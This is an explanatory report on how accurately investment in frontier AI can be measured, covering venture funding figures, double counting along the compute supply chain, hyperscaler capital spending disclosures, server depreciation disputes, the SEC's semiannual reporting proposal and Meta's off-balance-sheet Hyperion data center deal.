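# How accurately investment in frontier AI can be measured, and what governments can do with the figures

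## What counts as investment in frontier AI, and who needs the figure

Frontier AI means the most capable general AI models of the day, and a frontier AI developer is a company that trains them. The United States has only a handful. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) includes OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceX/xAI among them. Investment in frontier AI is, loosely, the money that goes into making these models and into the data centers, chips and other equipment they require.

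Governments would like to know how much that is, but no statistical office publishes a figure. In the United States, the job would fall to the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which compiles the national accounts, the official statistics of production, spending and investment used to calculate gross domestic product (GDP). In May 2026, the agency acknowledged in its *Research Spotlights* that those accounts have no direct line item for AI.

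Published estimates of AI investment measure different things. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey of the field, includes three examples. Investors put $344.7 billion into private AI companies in 2025. OpenAI spent about $16 billion on computing that year. The Stargate joint venture planned to invest between $100 billion and $500 billion in US data centers by 2029. All three figures are reasonable, but adding any two together or substituting one for another would give a meaningless result.

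### What a spending figure can mean

Capital expenditure, or capex, is what a company spends in a period on long-lived assets such as buildings and servers. Running costs pay for things the company uses up as it goes, such as wages, electricity and rent. For AI the line between them falls in an odd place. A developer that buys 10,000 chips reports capex. A developer that rents the same 10,000 chips usually reports a running cost, although it can train the same model with them. National accountants face a similar problem, according to Brookings' *Counting AI*: much of what firms spend on building models and curating datasets enters the accounts as ordinary operating cost, so the country's stock of capital looks smaller than it is. (Whether a trained model should count as an asset at all is a question that accountants are still arguing over.)

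Some investment figures include money that nobody has spent yet. A commitment is a signed promise to pay later, for instance under a lease that has not begun. An announced plan is much less certain, as the Stargate range suggests, with a top five times its bottom. Stanford HAI's timeline of 2025 mixes such plans with completed deals, listing Anthropic's $13 billion funding round alongside OpenAI's $300 billion cloud contract with Oracle, which only begins in 2027. Forecasts cause the same confusion. In *How Has AI Changed The Economy?*, Zitron (2026), a hostile critic of the industry, makes the fair complaint that a Wall Street Journal chart of AI's share of GDP ran from 2025 to 2032, so six of its eight years were estimates.

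AI developers also use computing capacity that they don't own. Carollo and colleagues describe how developers build some of their capacity and buy or lease the rest, particularly from hyperscalers. These are the few companies (Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle) that own very large data centers and mostly rent out the computing or use it themselves. Stanford HAI puts 2025 spending on compute (computing capacity or computing work) at about $16.3 billion for OpenAI and $6.8 billion for Anthropic. Most of that was rent. Capex statistics sort chips by owner, so they attribute most of this capacity to other companies. Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026) warn in *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, a Federal Reserve note, that hyperscalers increasingly lease data centers themselves, so their headline capex could understate AI building by a growing margin.

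Comparisons between countries are also hard to interpret. Stanford HAI reports that private AI investment in 2025 was $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, a ratio of 23 to 1. These totals are based on where the companies that raised the money are from, which is a poor guide to where they spent it. As Brookings points out, a US company's AI system might run on servers in several countries. The Chinese figure also leaves out state investment funds, which put an estimated $184 billion into AI companies between 2000 and 2023. That sum covers more than two decades, so it can't be added to one year's private total, but it gives reason to doubt that the ratio reflects total investment in the two countries.

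Finally, most AI is not frontier AI. Stanford HAI's $344.7 billion total covers thousands of deals, over 4,400 of them below $50 million. Companies working on generative AI (models that produce text, images or code) received $170.9 billion. A category that combines AI infrastructure, models, research and governance received $143.2 billion. Both categories include frontier developers, but neither total separates them from other companies.

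### Venture funding

Venture funding is probably the easiest AI figure to find, and newspapers routinely call it investment. When a startup sells new shares, it receives the investors' cash, which it may spend on chips or salaries or leave unspent for years. When an existing shareholder sells out, or one company buys another, the cash goes to the previous owners, and the sale itself adds no chips to the industry. Stanford HAI's broadest total for 2025, which it calls corporate investment, was $581.7 billion. Mergers and acquisitions made up $214.4 billion of that, or 37%.

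The firms that compile these figures agree fairly well on how much venture money is invested but poorly on how much of it goes to AI. For the third quarter of 2026, the data company Crunchbase counted $159 billion across all sectors (International Business Times, *AI is Taking Almost Two Thirds of All Venture Funding*, 2026) and the accounting firm KPMG counted $170.9 billion (Financial News, *AI megadeals drive venture capital to $170.9bn in third quarter*, 2026), a gap of about 7%.

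Estimates of AI's share of global venture capital differ widely. Bain's *Global Venture Capital Outlook* (2026) put it at "more than a quarter" for 2025. The data firm CB Insights, cited in Foley & Lardner's *What's new in venture capital?* (2025), put it at 51% for the first three quarters of that year. Leaving out the fourth quarter cannot explain the gap, because even if AI companies had raised nothing in it, their share for the year would still have been about 38%, assuming the quarters were of similar size. Most likely the two firms disagree about which companies are AI companies, and startups have an incentive to describe themselves that way.

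Venture totals also swing sharply from quarter to quarter. KPMG's *Venture Pulse Q1 2026* (2026) shows all venture investment rising from $128.6 billion in one quarter to $330.9 billion in the next, and two quarters later KPMG's figure had fallen by almost half. A few very large funding rounds can move the total this much, while construction changes more slowly. By Crunchbase's count, 27 companies that each raised $1 billion or more took around a third of all venture funding in the third quarter of 2026.

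### One sum, reported four times

Adding such figures up can count the same money more than once, even when every party reports its part truthfully. Suppose an investor pays $10 billion for new shares in a developer, which spends $2 billion on staff and $8 billion on renting computing from a cloud company. The cloud company spends $6 billion of that on chips, and the other $2 billion covers electricity, wages and profit.

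| Who reports | What the figure measures | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Investor | AI funding round | 10 |
| Developer | Spending on compute | 8 |
| Cloud company | Capital expenditure | 6 |
| Chipmaker | Sales of AI chips | 6 |
| | **Sum of the four** | **30** |

The four figures add up to $30 billion, but only $10 billion entered this chain, and $6 billion of that bought lasting equipment. The $6 billion spent on chips is counted in all four figures, so it accounts for $24 billion of the total. The cloud company's other $2 billion is counted in two of them and accounts for $4 billion. The developer's $2 billion wage bill is counted once, in the funding round.

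The right figure is $6 billion if the question is how much equipment the industry gained, and $10 billion if the question is what the developer's work cost. A figure of $30 billion is wrong in either case.

National accountants treat the developer's rent as intermediate consumption, meaning goods and services that a business uses up in production, and count the chips once, as the cloud company's investment. If the chips come from abroad, the accountants also subtract $6 billion of imports, so the purchase leaves GDP roughly unchanged. Soto and colleagues say that AI equipment's contribution to growth is hard to measure partly because the equipment has a high import content.

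Real chains are more complicated, mainly because of timing. A cloud company has to buy the chips before it can rent them out. If the developer pays its $8 billion evenly over four years, the four figures for the first year are $10 billion, $2 billion, $6 billion and $6 billion. The cloud company also reports $6 billion of signed business that it has yet to deliver, which could be wrongly added as a fifth figure. In some real deals the investor is also the chipmaker, which in this example would mean that $6 billion of its own money comes back to it as sales.

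### How accurate is accurate enough

A figure is accurate enough when its error is too small to change the decision at hand. Suppose a rule applies to any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on compute. If a developer's spending is estimated at $5 billion, the rule applies even if the estimate is off by half. If the estimate is $1.1 billion and could be off by a fifth, the developer's spending could be above or below the threshold, even though this estimate is more precise.

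The kind of error matters as well as its size. The $30 billion total above is five times the value of the equipment bought, but it would still give the right growth rate if the links in the chain stayed in the same proportion to each other from year to year. There is little reason to expect that, because hyperscalers are moving from owning to leasing.

Four uses come up again and again, and they ask for quite different things.

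Central banks and finance ministries want to track growth and financial risk. For growth, a rough figure is often enough if it arrives quickly and errs in the same direction each time. BEA's *Private fixed investment in information processing equipment and software* (2026) is about the closest official series. It includes spending unrelated to AI, such as office computers and payroll software, but its rise from an annual rate of $1,311 billion in the first quarter of 2025 to $1,562 billion a year later still suggests that the boom continued. Anton Korinek and Patrick McKelvey argued in 2026, in a passage quoted by Global Advisors, that even imperfect measures are more informative for policymakers than the assumption in conventional projections that the AI sector is small and grows slowly. That seems right for tracking growth. Tracking financial risk requires more detail, because supervisors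 need to know about promised spending as well as payments, and how many of those promises depend on the same few companies.

A national total is almost no help to a regulator who wants to know which companies can train the largest models. Training one leading model can take tens of thousands of linked chips in a single data center, according to Carollo and colleagues, so the useful figure is the number of chips each company can use. An error of a factor of two might be harmless if the leaders have ten times the capacity of everyone else, but it would make the count useless for this purpose if a dozen companies were close to the threshold for training such a model.

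Officials who enforce export controls, which restrict the sale of advanced chips to certain countries, need something closer to an inventory. If a chipmaker ships five million chips a year and officials can account for 99% of them, the 50,000 missing chips could be enough to train a frontier model. An economist would be very happy with an error of 1%, but the officials have to find out where those particular chips went.

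Verifying an agreed limit is harder still. If states agreed to cap the size of training runs or the number of chips in use, each would want to know the largest violation the others could hide, rather than the average error of the count. The government under inspection would also control most of the records, whereas an exporting country can demand records from its own chipmakers. A false alarm could wreck the agreement about as easily as a missed violation could. Dollar figures would probably only help inspectors decide where to look.

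### Why there is no official series

Statistical agencies sort the economy by industry and by type of product, and AI is neither. Highfill, Wasshausen and Prunchak (2026), in *Measuring AI's direct contribution to US GDP*, explain that national accountants sometimes build a satellite account for activities that span several industries. This supplementary account gathers the scattered pieces in one place. Without one, analysts have to use categories that fit badly, and Soto and colleagues review the main ones. The Census Bureau's data center series covers construction, though most of the value is not in the buildings. BEA's series for computers and related equipment includes servers but also ordinary office machines. Maharaj, Forshay and Janocha Redmond (2026), in *AI and the rise of software investment*, write that the Bureau of Labor Statistics' productivity statistics capture AI only implicitly,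 within the measure of software.

Surveys could fill some of the gap, but so far they have mostly measured whether firms use AI, and seldom how much they spend on it. Goldschlag's *Measuring the Economic Effects of AI* reports that the 2025 wave of a large Census Bureau business survey is set to include a question on AI expenses. The bureau is slow to release results, though, and by mid-2026 it had released only the data for 2023.

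BEA is working on something more ambitious. Its director, Arora (2026), promised experimental statistics on the size of the American AI economy before the end of the year, covering data center construction, algorithm development and energy use, among other things. In late November BEA still listed them as planned, now under the heading "super intelligence", the term that a September 2026 presidential order required federal agencies to use. The statistics should help people who track economic growth, but they are unlikely to identify who can train a frontier model because they measure AI production across the whole US economy.

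The idea that governments should collect such information is older than the boom. In *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*, Whittlestone and Clark (2021) proposed that governments build their own capacity to measure AI continuously instead of convening experts whenever something surprised them. Most of the proposal concerned the abilities and harms of AI systems, but the suggested pilot projects included tracking what each sector spends on AI, and tracking which actors control talent, data and computing power, so that policymakers would know whom they might need to regulate. They also thought governments could roughly estimate the cost of training large systems, mainly to set research grants at a sensible level.

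Whittlestone and Clark predicted that if governments did nothing, private companies would pay for the measuring and shape it to their own commercial interests. The prediction about who would pay has roughly come true, at least for venture funding, where every total above relies on a commercial firm's work. Clark, who works at Anthropic, a frontier developer, was still unhappy with the official numbers in 2026. He wrote in the newsletter Import AI that the vast majority of economic data showed nothing especially unusual.

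The 2021 proposal would give governments only modest access to company information. They would study what was commercially available and see no more than an ordinary customer could, although the proposal allowed for confidential sharing between industry and government where security was at stake. A customer's view, together with published company accounts, may well be enough for following the economy. It would be of little use for detecting smuggled chips or a secret training run, because customers don't see those.

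## The capital spending that the largest cloud companies report

The most quoted figure for AI investment is the combined capital spending of Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta. They spent about $410 billion in 2025, according to the technology site Tom's Hardware. The plans they gave investors in October 2026 total $720 billion to $740 billion for 2026, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), a blog post that tallies the figures each quarter.

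Reported capital spending (capex) is a good record of the money a company spends on property and equipment. Listed companies have to publish it, auditors check it once a year, and executives risk prosecution if they falsify it. Problems arise when people add up figures from companies that define capex differently, or treat the total as spending on AI.

### Where the number comes from

Listed US companies report capex in Form 10-Q, which they file quarterly with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator. It appears in the cash flow statement under investing activities, on a line usually called "purchases of property and equipment". Amazon (2026) reported $54.2 billion on this line for the second quarter of 2026 and, just below it, $1.1 billion received from property sales and incentives.

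Analysts differ on whether to subtract those receipts. Amazon's release has no column for calendar 2025, but the periods it covers imply purchases of $131.8 billion that year, or $128.3 billion after receipts, a difference of less than 3%. *Amazon delivers disappointing 3Q results and offers cautious outlook for holiday period*, an Associated Press article (D'Innocenzio, 2026), uses the lower figure. Soto and colleagues chart purchases before receipts in their Federal Reserve note.

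Finance leases can make a bigger difference. These are long leases that accountants treat as purchases on credit, so the company records a building as its own asset and pays for it over many years. Microsoft (2026) reported capex of $41 billion for the quarter that ended in June, including $5.6 billion of finance leases, but it paid $35.8 billion in cash for property and equipment. Amazon's guidance covers only cash spending. For Amazon's third quarter, Fitzgerald gets $78.7 billion including finance leases. *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会* (鲍, 2026), a Chinese report on the company's earnings call, gives $75.9 billion.

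Fiscal years are another trap. Microsoft's ends in June, so anyone who adds its annual total to the other companies' calendar-year totals mixes half of one year with half of the next. (Its guidance for 2026 does follow the calendar year.)

A change in accounting assumptions can also move the total without any change in what a company builds. In July 2026, Microsoft raised the assumed life of its data centers and offices from 15 years to 25. Under US rules, a lease that runs for most of an asset's life generally counts as a finance lease. A new 15-year lease covers all of a 15-year life but only 60% of a 25-year life, so it may well count as an operating lease, which is treated as ordinary rent and left out of capex. Microsoft said that its investment plans for 2026 were otherwise unchanged, but it reset its capex guidance to about $175 billion, and anyone who followed only that figure would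 have concluded that it was building less.

### Guidance and outcomes

By the end of September 2026, the four companies had spent a little over $515 billion, according to Fitzgerald, so almost 30% of the year's total was still a forecast. In January, their plans had totaled roughly $640 billion, including an estimate for Microsoft. The October total was $80 billion to $100 billion higher than that.

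Some of that increase bought no extra capacity. D'Innocenzio reports that Amazon raised its planned capital spending from $200 billion to $220 billion, and that its chief executive, Andy Jassy, gave the higher cost of memory chips as the main reason. A government would have been mostly wrong to interpret the extra $20 billion as more computing power.

Annual forecasts made late in the year are more accurate. In October 2025, Amazon expected to spend about $125 billion that year, according to CRN's *Amazon Q3 Results* (2025), and missed by about 3%. Microsoft's quarterly forecasts have missed by more, in both directions. It predicted $30 billion for the third quarter of 2025 and spent $34.9 billion, as the advisory firm Directions on Microsoft (2025) noted. For the same quarter of 2026, it predicted more than $50 billion, and Fitzgerald's totals imply that it spent about $45 billion. Microsoft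 then lowered its guidance for the year to $170 billion because outside suppliers delivered capacity late.

The companies' 2026 guidance implies fourth-quarter spending that looks a little odd. Meta would have to spend at least $49 billion, up from $34.9 billion in the third quarter, to reach the bottom of its range. Alphabet would need to spend at least $63 billion, up from $51.4 billion. Amazon had spent about $172 billion of its forecast $220 billion by the end of September, which leaves $48 billion for the fourth quarter, down from $75.9 billion in the third. Amazon will either slow its spending sharply or exceed its forecast. A 5% error in the four-company total would not be surprising.

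### How much of it is AI

These errors are much smaller than the uncertainty about what the money buys. D'Innocenzio points out that Amazon's $220 billion includes robots and satellites. Amazon also builds warehouses. Soto and colleagues found that servers and networking equipment made up only about a third of Amazon's gross property balance at the end of 2025.

AI's share of Amazon's purchases this year could be quite different from that third. The gross balance covers everything the company owns and has not yet retired, at its original price, so it includes warehouses built long before the AI boom. The other two-thirds also include data center buildings, some of which are full of AI chips. On the other hand, many of Amazon's servers run websites and databases.

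Amazon's other figures allow a rough guess at AI's share of its capital spending. Its net purchases in the year to June 2026 were $169 billion, up $66 billion on the year before, and Amazon attributes the rise primarily to AI. If all of the rise and none of the earlier spending went to AI, AI's share would be 39%. It is probably higher, because Amazon was already buying AI chips in the earlier year. Amazon Web Services (AWS), its cloud division, accounted for $51.1 billion of the $78.7 billion Amazon spent in the third quarter of 2026, or 65%. (Fitzgerald's text has 73%, which doesn't match those figures.) Since AWS also buys ordinary servers, 65% seems a sensible ceiling. A range of 40% to 65% would put Amazon's AI spending for 2026 between $88 billion and $143 billion, a wide range for the largest spender of the four companies.

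Researchers can study capex more closely where companies disclose more about it. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI trends, published two studies of capex by Isabel Juniewicz in its *Data Insights* series. The first, from February 2026, found that hyperscaler capex had quadrupled since OpenAI released its GPT-4 model in 2023. The second, published a week later, examined what Microsoft had been buying.

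Epoch AI relied on the machine-readable tags that companies attach to each figure in their filings so that software can extract it. Some tags are standard, such as the one for land, and others belong to a single company, such as Microsoft's tag for computer hardware and software. Microsoft divides its property into five tagged categories in the notes to its accounts, and Epoch AI compared the balance in each category at the beginning and end of the second half of 2025.

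The total had grown by $68 billion. Servers, networking equipment and internal software accounted for about $39 billion of the growth (57%), and buildings for about $27 billion (39%).

Epoch AI looked at growth in property because part of capex only replaces worn-out machines. When Microsoft replaces an old server, the purchase raises its property balance and the retirement lowers it by roughly the same amount, so growth in the balance mostly reflects expansion. The balance grows by additions minus retirements. In this case, additions were about $65 billion of capex, by Epoch AI's definition, plus a $16 billion increase in Microsoft's unpaid bills for property. Retirements lowered the balance by about $13 billion, so it grew by about $68 billion (65 + 16 − 13).

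The $16 billion matters because it shows that capex lags behind the capacity that exists now. Companies commonly count equipment as capex when they pay for it, which may be three months or more after it arrives. In this half-year, the equipment and buildings that Microsoft had received but not yet paid for grew by an amount equal to a quarter of its capex.

The study does not directly show that the purchases were for AI, because the hardware category combines AI chips with ordinary processors and Microsoft does not publish the share of either. Epoch AI infers the role of AI from executives' remarks on earnings calls and from other analysts, which is reasonable but leaves AI's share unmeasured. The 57% also understates the share of Microsoft's purchases that are computers, because computers wear out faster than buildings and account for most retirements. Microsoft said that short-lived assets,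 mainly processors of both kinds, made up about two-thirds of its capital spending in the quarter to June 2026. It added that customers were using AI and non-AI infrastructure together.

The method is hard to extend to the whole industry because Microsoft and Meta are the only hyperscalers that publish these categories every quarter. The others publish them once a year.

### Four totals for 2026

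Fitzgerald's total covers all the capital spending of four companies. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*, gives a total of $828 billion for five companies. The market research firm TrendForce expects more than $886.7 billion from nine, as reported in Evertiq's *AI server shipments forecast raised to 31% YoY in 2026*. Of these sources, only Goldman Sachs' *Global AI Investment Is Forecast to Exceed $1 Trillion in 2026* (2026) tries to separate AI investment from other spending.

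| Source | 2026 total, billions of dollars | Whose spending | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitzgerald | 720–740 | Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft | All capex |
| Quiroz-Gutierrez | Up to 828 | The same four and SpaceX | All capex |
| TrendForce, in Evertiq | More than 886.7 | The same four, Oracle, ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu | All capex |
| Goldman Sachs | About 1,000, of which 581 in the United States | AI-related companies worldwide | AI only |

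The first two totals differ only in whether they include SpaceX, which owns the developer xAI and plans to spend up to $88 billion. Adding that to $740 billion gives $828 billion. Fortune's headline calls the whole sum "AI capex", although SpaceX also builds rockets and some of its spending may go to them.

TrendForce leaves SpaceX out and adds Oracle and four Chinese companies. It attributes nearly 90% of its total to the five American companies, which leaves about $90 billion for the four Chinese companies. Its American total is a little under $60 billion above the top of Fitzgerald's range. Oracle presumably accounts for most of the difference, but TrendForce may also have used different forecasts for the other American companies.

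Goldman Sachs starts from analysts' average forecast of capital spending by US hyperscalers, $794 billion. It subtracts what the hyperscalers spent in 2022, assuming that almost all of the increase since then is for AI. It adds AI-related spending by other listed companies, important private ones and companies abroad. It counts all of the private companies' capital spending as AI, but for most of the others it counts only the excess over 2022. It uses the locations of announced projects to estimate how much of the spending takes place in the United States.

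By this estimate, the $794 billion is about $200 billion too low for the world and about $200 billion too high for the United States. It comes this close to the world total only because the non-AI spending it includes partly offsets the spending of companies it leaves out, and these two errors may not offset each other next year.

The method's weak point is its 2022 baseline. The hyperscalers would probably have increased their spending even without an AI boom as their cloud businesses grew, and the method counts that growth as AI. Soto and colleagues raise a related problem with using a pre-2023 trend to identify AI investment in the official equipment statistics. As more time passes since the trend period, more changes unrelated to AI affect the comparison. Goldman Sachs checked its result against two other estimates, one based on the profits of companies that supply the boom and the other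 on government and trade data. Both gave about $1 trillion for the world and just under $600 billion for the United States. This agreement supports the arithmetic more than the baseline, since both checks also measure growth over an earlier level.

Goldman Sachs also tried to remove finance leases, because a property company that builds a data center and a hyperscaler that takes it on a finance lease may both report it as capex. Some companies do not separate finance leases from other capex, so some double counting may remain. FactSet, another data provider, includes both finance leases and customer prepayments. Its July estimate of hyperscaler capex was near $800 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Big Tech Earnings Put AI Returns in Focus Ahead of Fed Decision* (2026). That is within 1% of Goldman's total, although the two estimates count different things.

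Analysts can track the boom with any of the four totals, as long as they use the same one throughout. Only Goldman Sachs's $581 billion is an attempt to estimate how much AI investment takes place in the United States.

### What the accounts leave out

The cash flow statement gives only a worldwide figure for capex. Microsoft opened 31 data centers on five continents in the quarter to June 2026 and included their cost in a single capex total of $41 billion. Capex also excludes leases that have not begun and orders for equipment not yet delivered. For some of these companies, those commitments are now larger than a year's spending.

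The accounts don't show which chips the companies bought either. "Servers and networking equipment" might mean Nvidia's best AI chips, Google's own designs or ordinary processors, which differ enormously in what they can train. Alphabet reported that about 65% of its spending on technical infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 was for servers and networking, and the rest for data centers. That is more detail than most companies give, but it isn't enough to work out how many AI chips Alphabet bought.

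Determining how companies use the chips they buy is even harder. Directions on Microsoft reported that the chips Microsoft bought in the third quarter of 2025 were for cloud customers, its own applications, research by its product teams and replacing old equipment. A chip can move between these uses within a day, so an accountant probably could not assign it to just one, even if the law required it.

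Revenue is an unreliable guide to who rents the capacity. Microsoft said nearly 90% of its $214 billion in cloud revenue for fiscal 2026 came from customers other than frontier developers. But that revenue includes subscriptions to office software, which need much less computing than AI does, so frontier developers' share of the AI chips could be far above 10%. In the second quarter of 2026, AI brought in just over $25 billion of AWS's $169 billion in annualized revenue, or about 15%, while Amazon named AI as the main reason for its increased spending.

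Company totals are also a poor guide to which companies can train the largest models. Amazon's capex is higher than Meta's, but it includes spending on warehouses, and neither total shows which company could assemble the larger training cluster.

### How long a server lasts

A server's full price counts toward capex once, but the company deducts it from profit gradually, through depreciation, over the years it expects to use the machine. Alphabet generally assumes six years for servers and networking equipment, and 7 to 40 years for data centers. Epoch AI notes that Microsoft also uses six years for servers.

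The assumed useful life of the equipment affects profits considerably. If nearly all of Alphabet's $51.4 billion of capital spending in the third quarter of 2026 went on technical infrastructure, servers and networking cost about $33 billion. Depreciating that amount over six years would reduce profits by $5.6 billion a year, compared with $11.1 billion a year over three years.

Some investors think six years is too long a period over which to depreciate chips. In November 2025, the investor Michael Burry accused the hyperscalers of overstating their profits this way, arguing that Nvidia releases new chips every two or three years and that the old ones lose value as it does. Burry estimated that the companies would understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. Nvidia replied in a memo to analysts that its customers assume four to six years because the chips last that long,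 and that chips it had released in 2020 were still heavily used.

Both sides had a financial interest, since Burry had bet against Nvidia's shares and Nvidia sells the chips. They were also partly talking about different things, because a chip can run for six years and still lose most of its market value in three. The hyperscalers have both lengthened and shortened the useful lives they assume for their assets. Amazon cut the assumed life of some servers from six years to five at the start of 2025, citing the pace of change in AI. Microsoft defended its longer lives for buildings by pointing to its operating history and expected use. That argument would be less convincing for AI chips, which have a much shorter history.

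The dispute hardly matters for capex itself, except where an assumed life changes how a company classifies its leases. It should matter more to financial supervisors, because lenders and shareholders rely on the profits. It should also matter more to anyone who adds up several years of capex to estimate a company's computing capacity, because they have to decide when to stop counting old machines, and the depreciation schedule is a poor guide to when the company will switch them off.

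### Reporting twice a year

American companies may soon report less often. On May 5, 2026, the SEC proposed letting them replace the quarterly Form 10-Q with a half-yearly report called Form 10-S. Companies that switched could still publish first- and third-quarter figures in earnings releases, according to Deloitte's *SEC Proposes Optional Semiannual Reporting for Public Companies* (2026).

The CFA Institute, a professional body for investment analysts, and two other groups warned that the proposal would widen information gaps (Almazora, *SEC's quarterly reporting retreat meets an investor revolt*, 2026). Keep It Quarterly, the campaign against the proposal, says that more than 200,000 people sent comments and 99% of them were opposed (*200,000 Said No. The SEC Chairman Calls It a 'Misunderstanding.'*, 2026). The campaign still expects the SEC to go ahead. The law firm Davis Polk did not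 expect final rules before the end of 2026 and was unsure whether they would come in time for 2027 reports (*SEC proposes making quarterly reporting optional*). The SEC had apparently not adopted them by early December.

The new semiannual form would be due 40 or 45 days after the half-year ends, and an auditor would review it but not fully audit it, according to Mondaq's *SEC Proposes Amendments to Permit Optional Semiannual Reporting by Public Companies*. A large company that spends money at the beginning of January now has to report it in a filing by about May 10. Under the proposal, the company could report it as late as about August 9, some seven months after spending it.

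The companies would probably keep reporting the headline capex figure every quarter, because investors want it and earnings releases already contain it. Quarterly publication of the detailed notes is less certain. An earnings release need not include Microsoft's table of property by category, which Epoch AI used to separate computers from buildings. If Microsoft and Meta both chose the new form, no hyperscaler would have to publish that breakdown more than twice a year.

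## Meta's Louisiana data center and the commitments outside capital spending

Meta is building a data center campus called Hyperion in Richland Parish, Louisiana, and most of the construction cost will never appear in Meta's capital expenditure. A separate company owns the campus and will rent it to Meta from 2029. Meta's filings describe the deal in some detail, so Hyperion is a good example of how a large AI project can be missing from the most quoted investment figure.

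### How the Hyperion deal works

Meta (2025) announced the arrangement in October 2025. Funds managed by Blue Owl Capital, an investment firm, own 80% of a joint venture and Meta owns 20%, and they agreed to share the development cost of about $27 billion in the same proportions. That cost covers buildings and long-lived power, cooling and network infrastructure. It doesn't include servers, so Meta will presumably pay for the chips separately, as ordinary capex. Fortune (2026) reported in February that Meta seemed to be preparing for a much larger site than it first planned.

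Meta gave the venture land and unfinished construction, the Blue Owl funds put in about $7 billion in cash, and the venture paid Meta about $3 billion. Much of Blue Owl's money is borrowed. According to Villpress' *Meta Auditor EY Raised Red Flag on Data-Center Accounting*, a holding company called Beignet Investor, which owns Blue Owl's share, issued $27.3 billion of bonds. Bankers call a company that exists only to hold one project and its debt a special purpose vehicle. The bond issue is larger than Blue Owl's $21.6 billion share of the development cost, presumably in part because the bonds accrue interest for years before Meta pays any rent.

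According to Meta's quarterly report for March 2026, the lease on each building has an initial term of four years, with options to renew for up to 20 years in total. Rent for the initial terms totals $12.31 billion, or about $3.1 billion a year.

That is far too little to repay the bonds. They yielded 6.58% when issued, according to *Meta's $27 billion bet turns AI compute into Wall Street's hottest new investment* (Sharon Goldman, 2025). Interest alone therefore comes to about $1.8 billion a year. Even if every dollar of rent went to the bondholders, the vehicle would still owe them about $22 billion after four years.

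Meta therefore gave the venture a residual value guarantee, which covers the first 16 years of operation. If Meta ends a lease or does not renew it, and the property is then worth less than a set threshold, Meta may have to pay the difference. The threshold starts at about $28 billion, slightly more than the value of the bonds, and falls over time. For example, if Meta left the whole campus when the threshold was $25 billion and the market value was $15 billion, it would owe up to $10 billion. The guarantee set off a bidding war among lenders, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta's Backstop Is Linchpin for $26 Billion AI Data-Center Deal* (2025).

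Meta's total commitment depends on what happens after the first four years. If it renews every lease for the full 20 years at the same rent, it will pay about $62 billion. Meta puts its maximum loss at $45.99 billion, the sum of the initial rent, the full guarantee, its stake in the venture and the money it still has to contribute. It could lose that much only if the campus became worthless.

### Why the debt stays off Meta's balance sheet

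A company normally has to include another entity's debts in its own accounts if it controls that entity, which usually means owning most of its shares. For some entities, though, US rules use a different test, as the accounting newsletter deepquarry explains in *Beyond the hype*. A company must include such an entity if it has both the power to direct the activities that matter most to the entity's finances and a significant exposure to its losses or benefits.

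Meta's guarantee exposes it to losses, so whether it must include the venture in its own accounts depends on whether it controls the venture's most important decisions. Meta concluded that these are the decisions about remarketing the campus, such as negotiating with future tenants and selling buildings, and that it does not control them. If it had concluded otherwise, it would have reported the bonds as its own debt and the venture's construction spending as its own capex.

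One objection is that nobody needs to remarket the campus unless Meta leaves, and Meta decides whether to leave. Meta also manages the construction and the property. Ernst & Young, Meta's auditor, accepted the treatment but listed it in the annual report as a "critical audit matter", a label for areas that require especially difficult judgments. Villpress quotes the auditor as calling the work "especially challenging" because it was hard to determine which activities mattered most. The label does not mean that the auditor found an error, but 24/7 Wall St.'s *Uh-Oh! Is Meta Platforms Following in Enron's Footsteps?* (2026) treated it as a warning that Meta could be understating what it owes.

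Meta's own promises to the venture are subject to separate accounting tests, which the credit rating agency Moody's (2026) sets out in *Hyperscalers' reported AI-related lease commitments may understate economic risk*. A company counts the rent for a renewal period only if it is "reasonably certain" to renew, which Moody's interprets as a likelihood above 70%. Companies record most financial guarantees at fair value from the start, but they record a residual value guarantee inside a lease only if a payment is "probable". A payment is probable only if the lease is likely to end and the property's value is likely to fall below its threshold.

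Suppose Meta thinks there is a 60% chance it will renew. That is too low for Meta to count the renewal rent. It also means the lease will probably not end, so Meta does not count the guarantee either. Yet Meta will have to either stay and pay more rent or leave and risk paying out on the guarantee. Moody's says it may add its own estimate of the likely payments to a company's debt in such cases.

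The case for Meta's treatment is stronger than the comparison with Enron suggests. Meta cannot use the campus before 2029, and companies do not generally record a debt for something they have yet to receive. David Gonzales, one of the Moody's analysts, made this point about the five largest hyperscalers in Lichtenberg (2026), *Moody's flags $662 billion risk at the heart of the data center build-out*, denying that they had "avoided a liability through structuring". The doubt about renewal is also genuine. Key equipment in a data center lasts four to six years, so a tenant that renews may also have to pay for a new generation of chips. And investors demanded a yield that Sharon Goldman describes as close to junk-bond territory, despite an A+ credit rating, which suggests that they did not see the bonds as equivalent to a loan to Meta. (Privately placed bonds are also harder to sell, which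 would explain some of the yield.)

Anyone measuring investment can mostly ignore this dispute, because the construction takes place whichever company reports it. Spread over roughly four years, $27 billion is about $7 billion a year, or 5% of the $130 billion to $145 billion that Meta forecast in July for its 2026 capex. If Hyperion were the only such deal, leaving it out would be a tolerable error. But in March 2026 Meta approved a plan for another, in which it would transfer $1.48 billion of data center assets to a third party for joint development, and most of the sector's leases need no joint venture.

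### Leases that have not begun

A company generally adds a signed lease to its balance sheet when the building is ready for use. Until then, it discloses the future payments in a note to its accounts. Reuters' *AI data-centre race builds $1 trillion lease burden for Big Tech* (2026) found that, for the five large hyperscalers, these payments were nearly four times the lease liabilities already recorded.

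Moody's counted $662 billion of leases that had not yet begun at the end of 2025, up from $231 billion a year earlier. By March 2026, the total had passed $700 billion, according to Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft, Meta Fuel $700 Billion Boom in Data Center Leases* (2026). In August, Morgan Stanley put these leases at $1.1 trillion and counted another $1.7 trillion of purchase commitments, which are signed orders for items such as chips, memory and networking gear (Axios' *Why Big Tech's AI spending is bigger than you think*). In October, Bloomberg put leases and orders together at more than $3 trillion, according to Stanciuc's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (2026).

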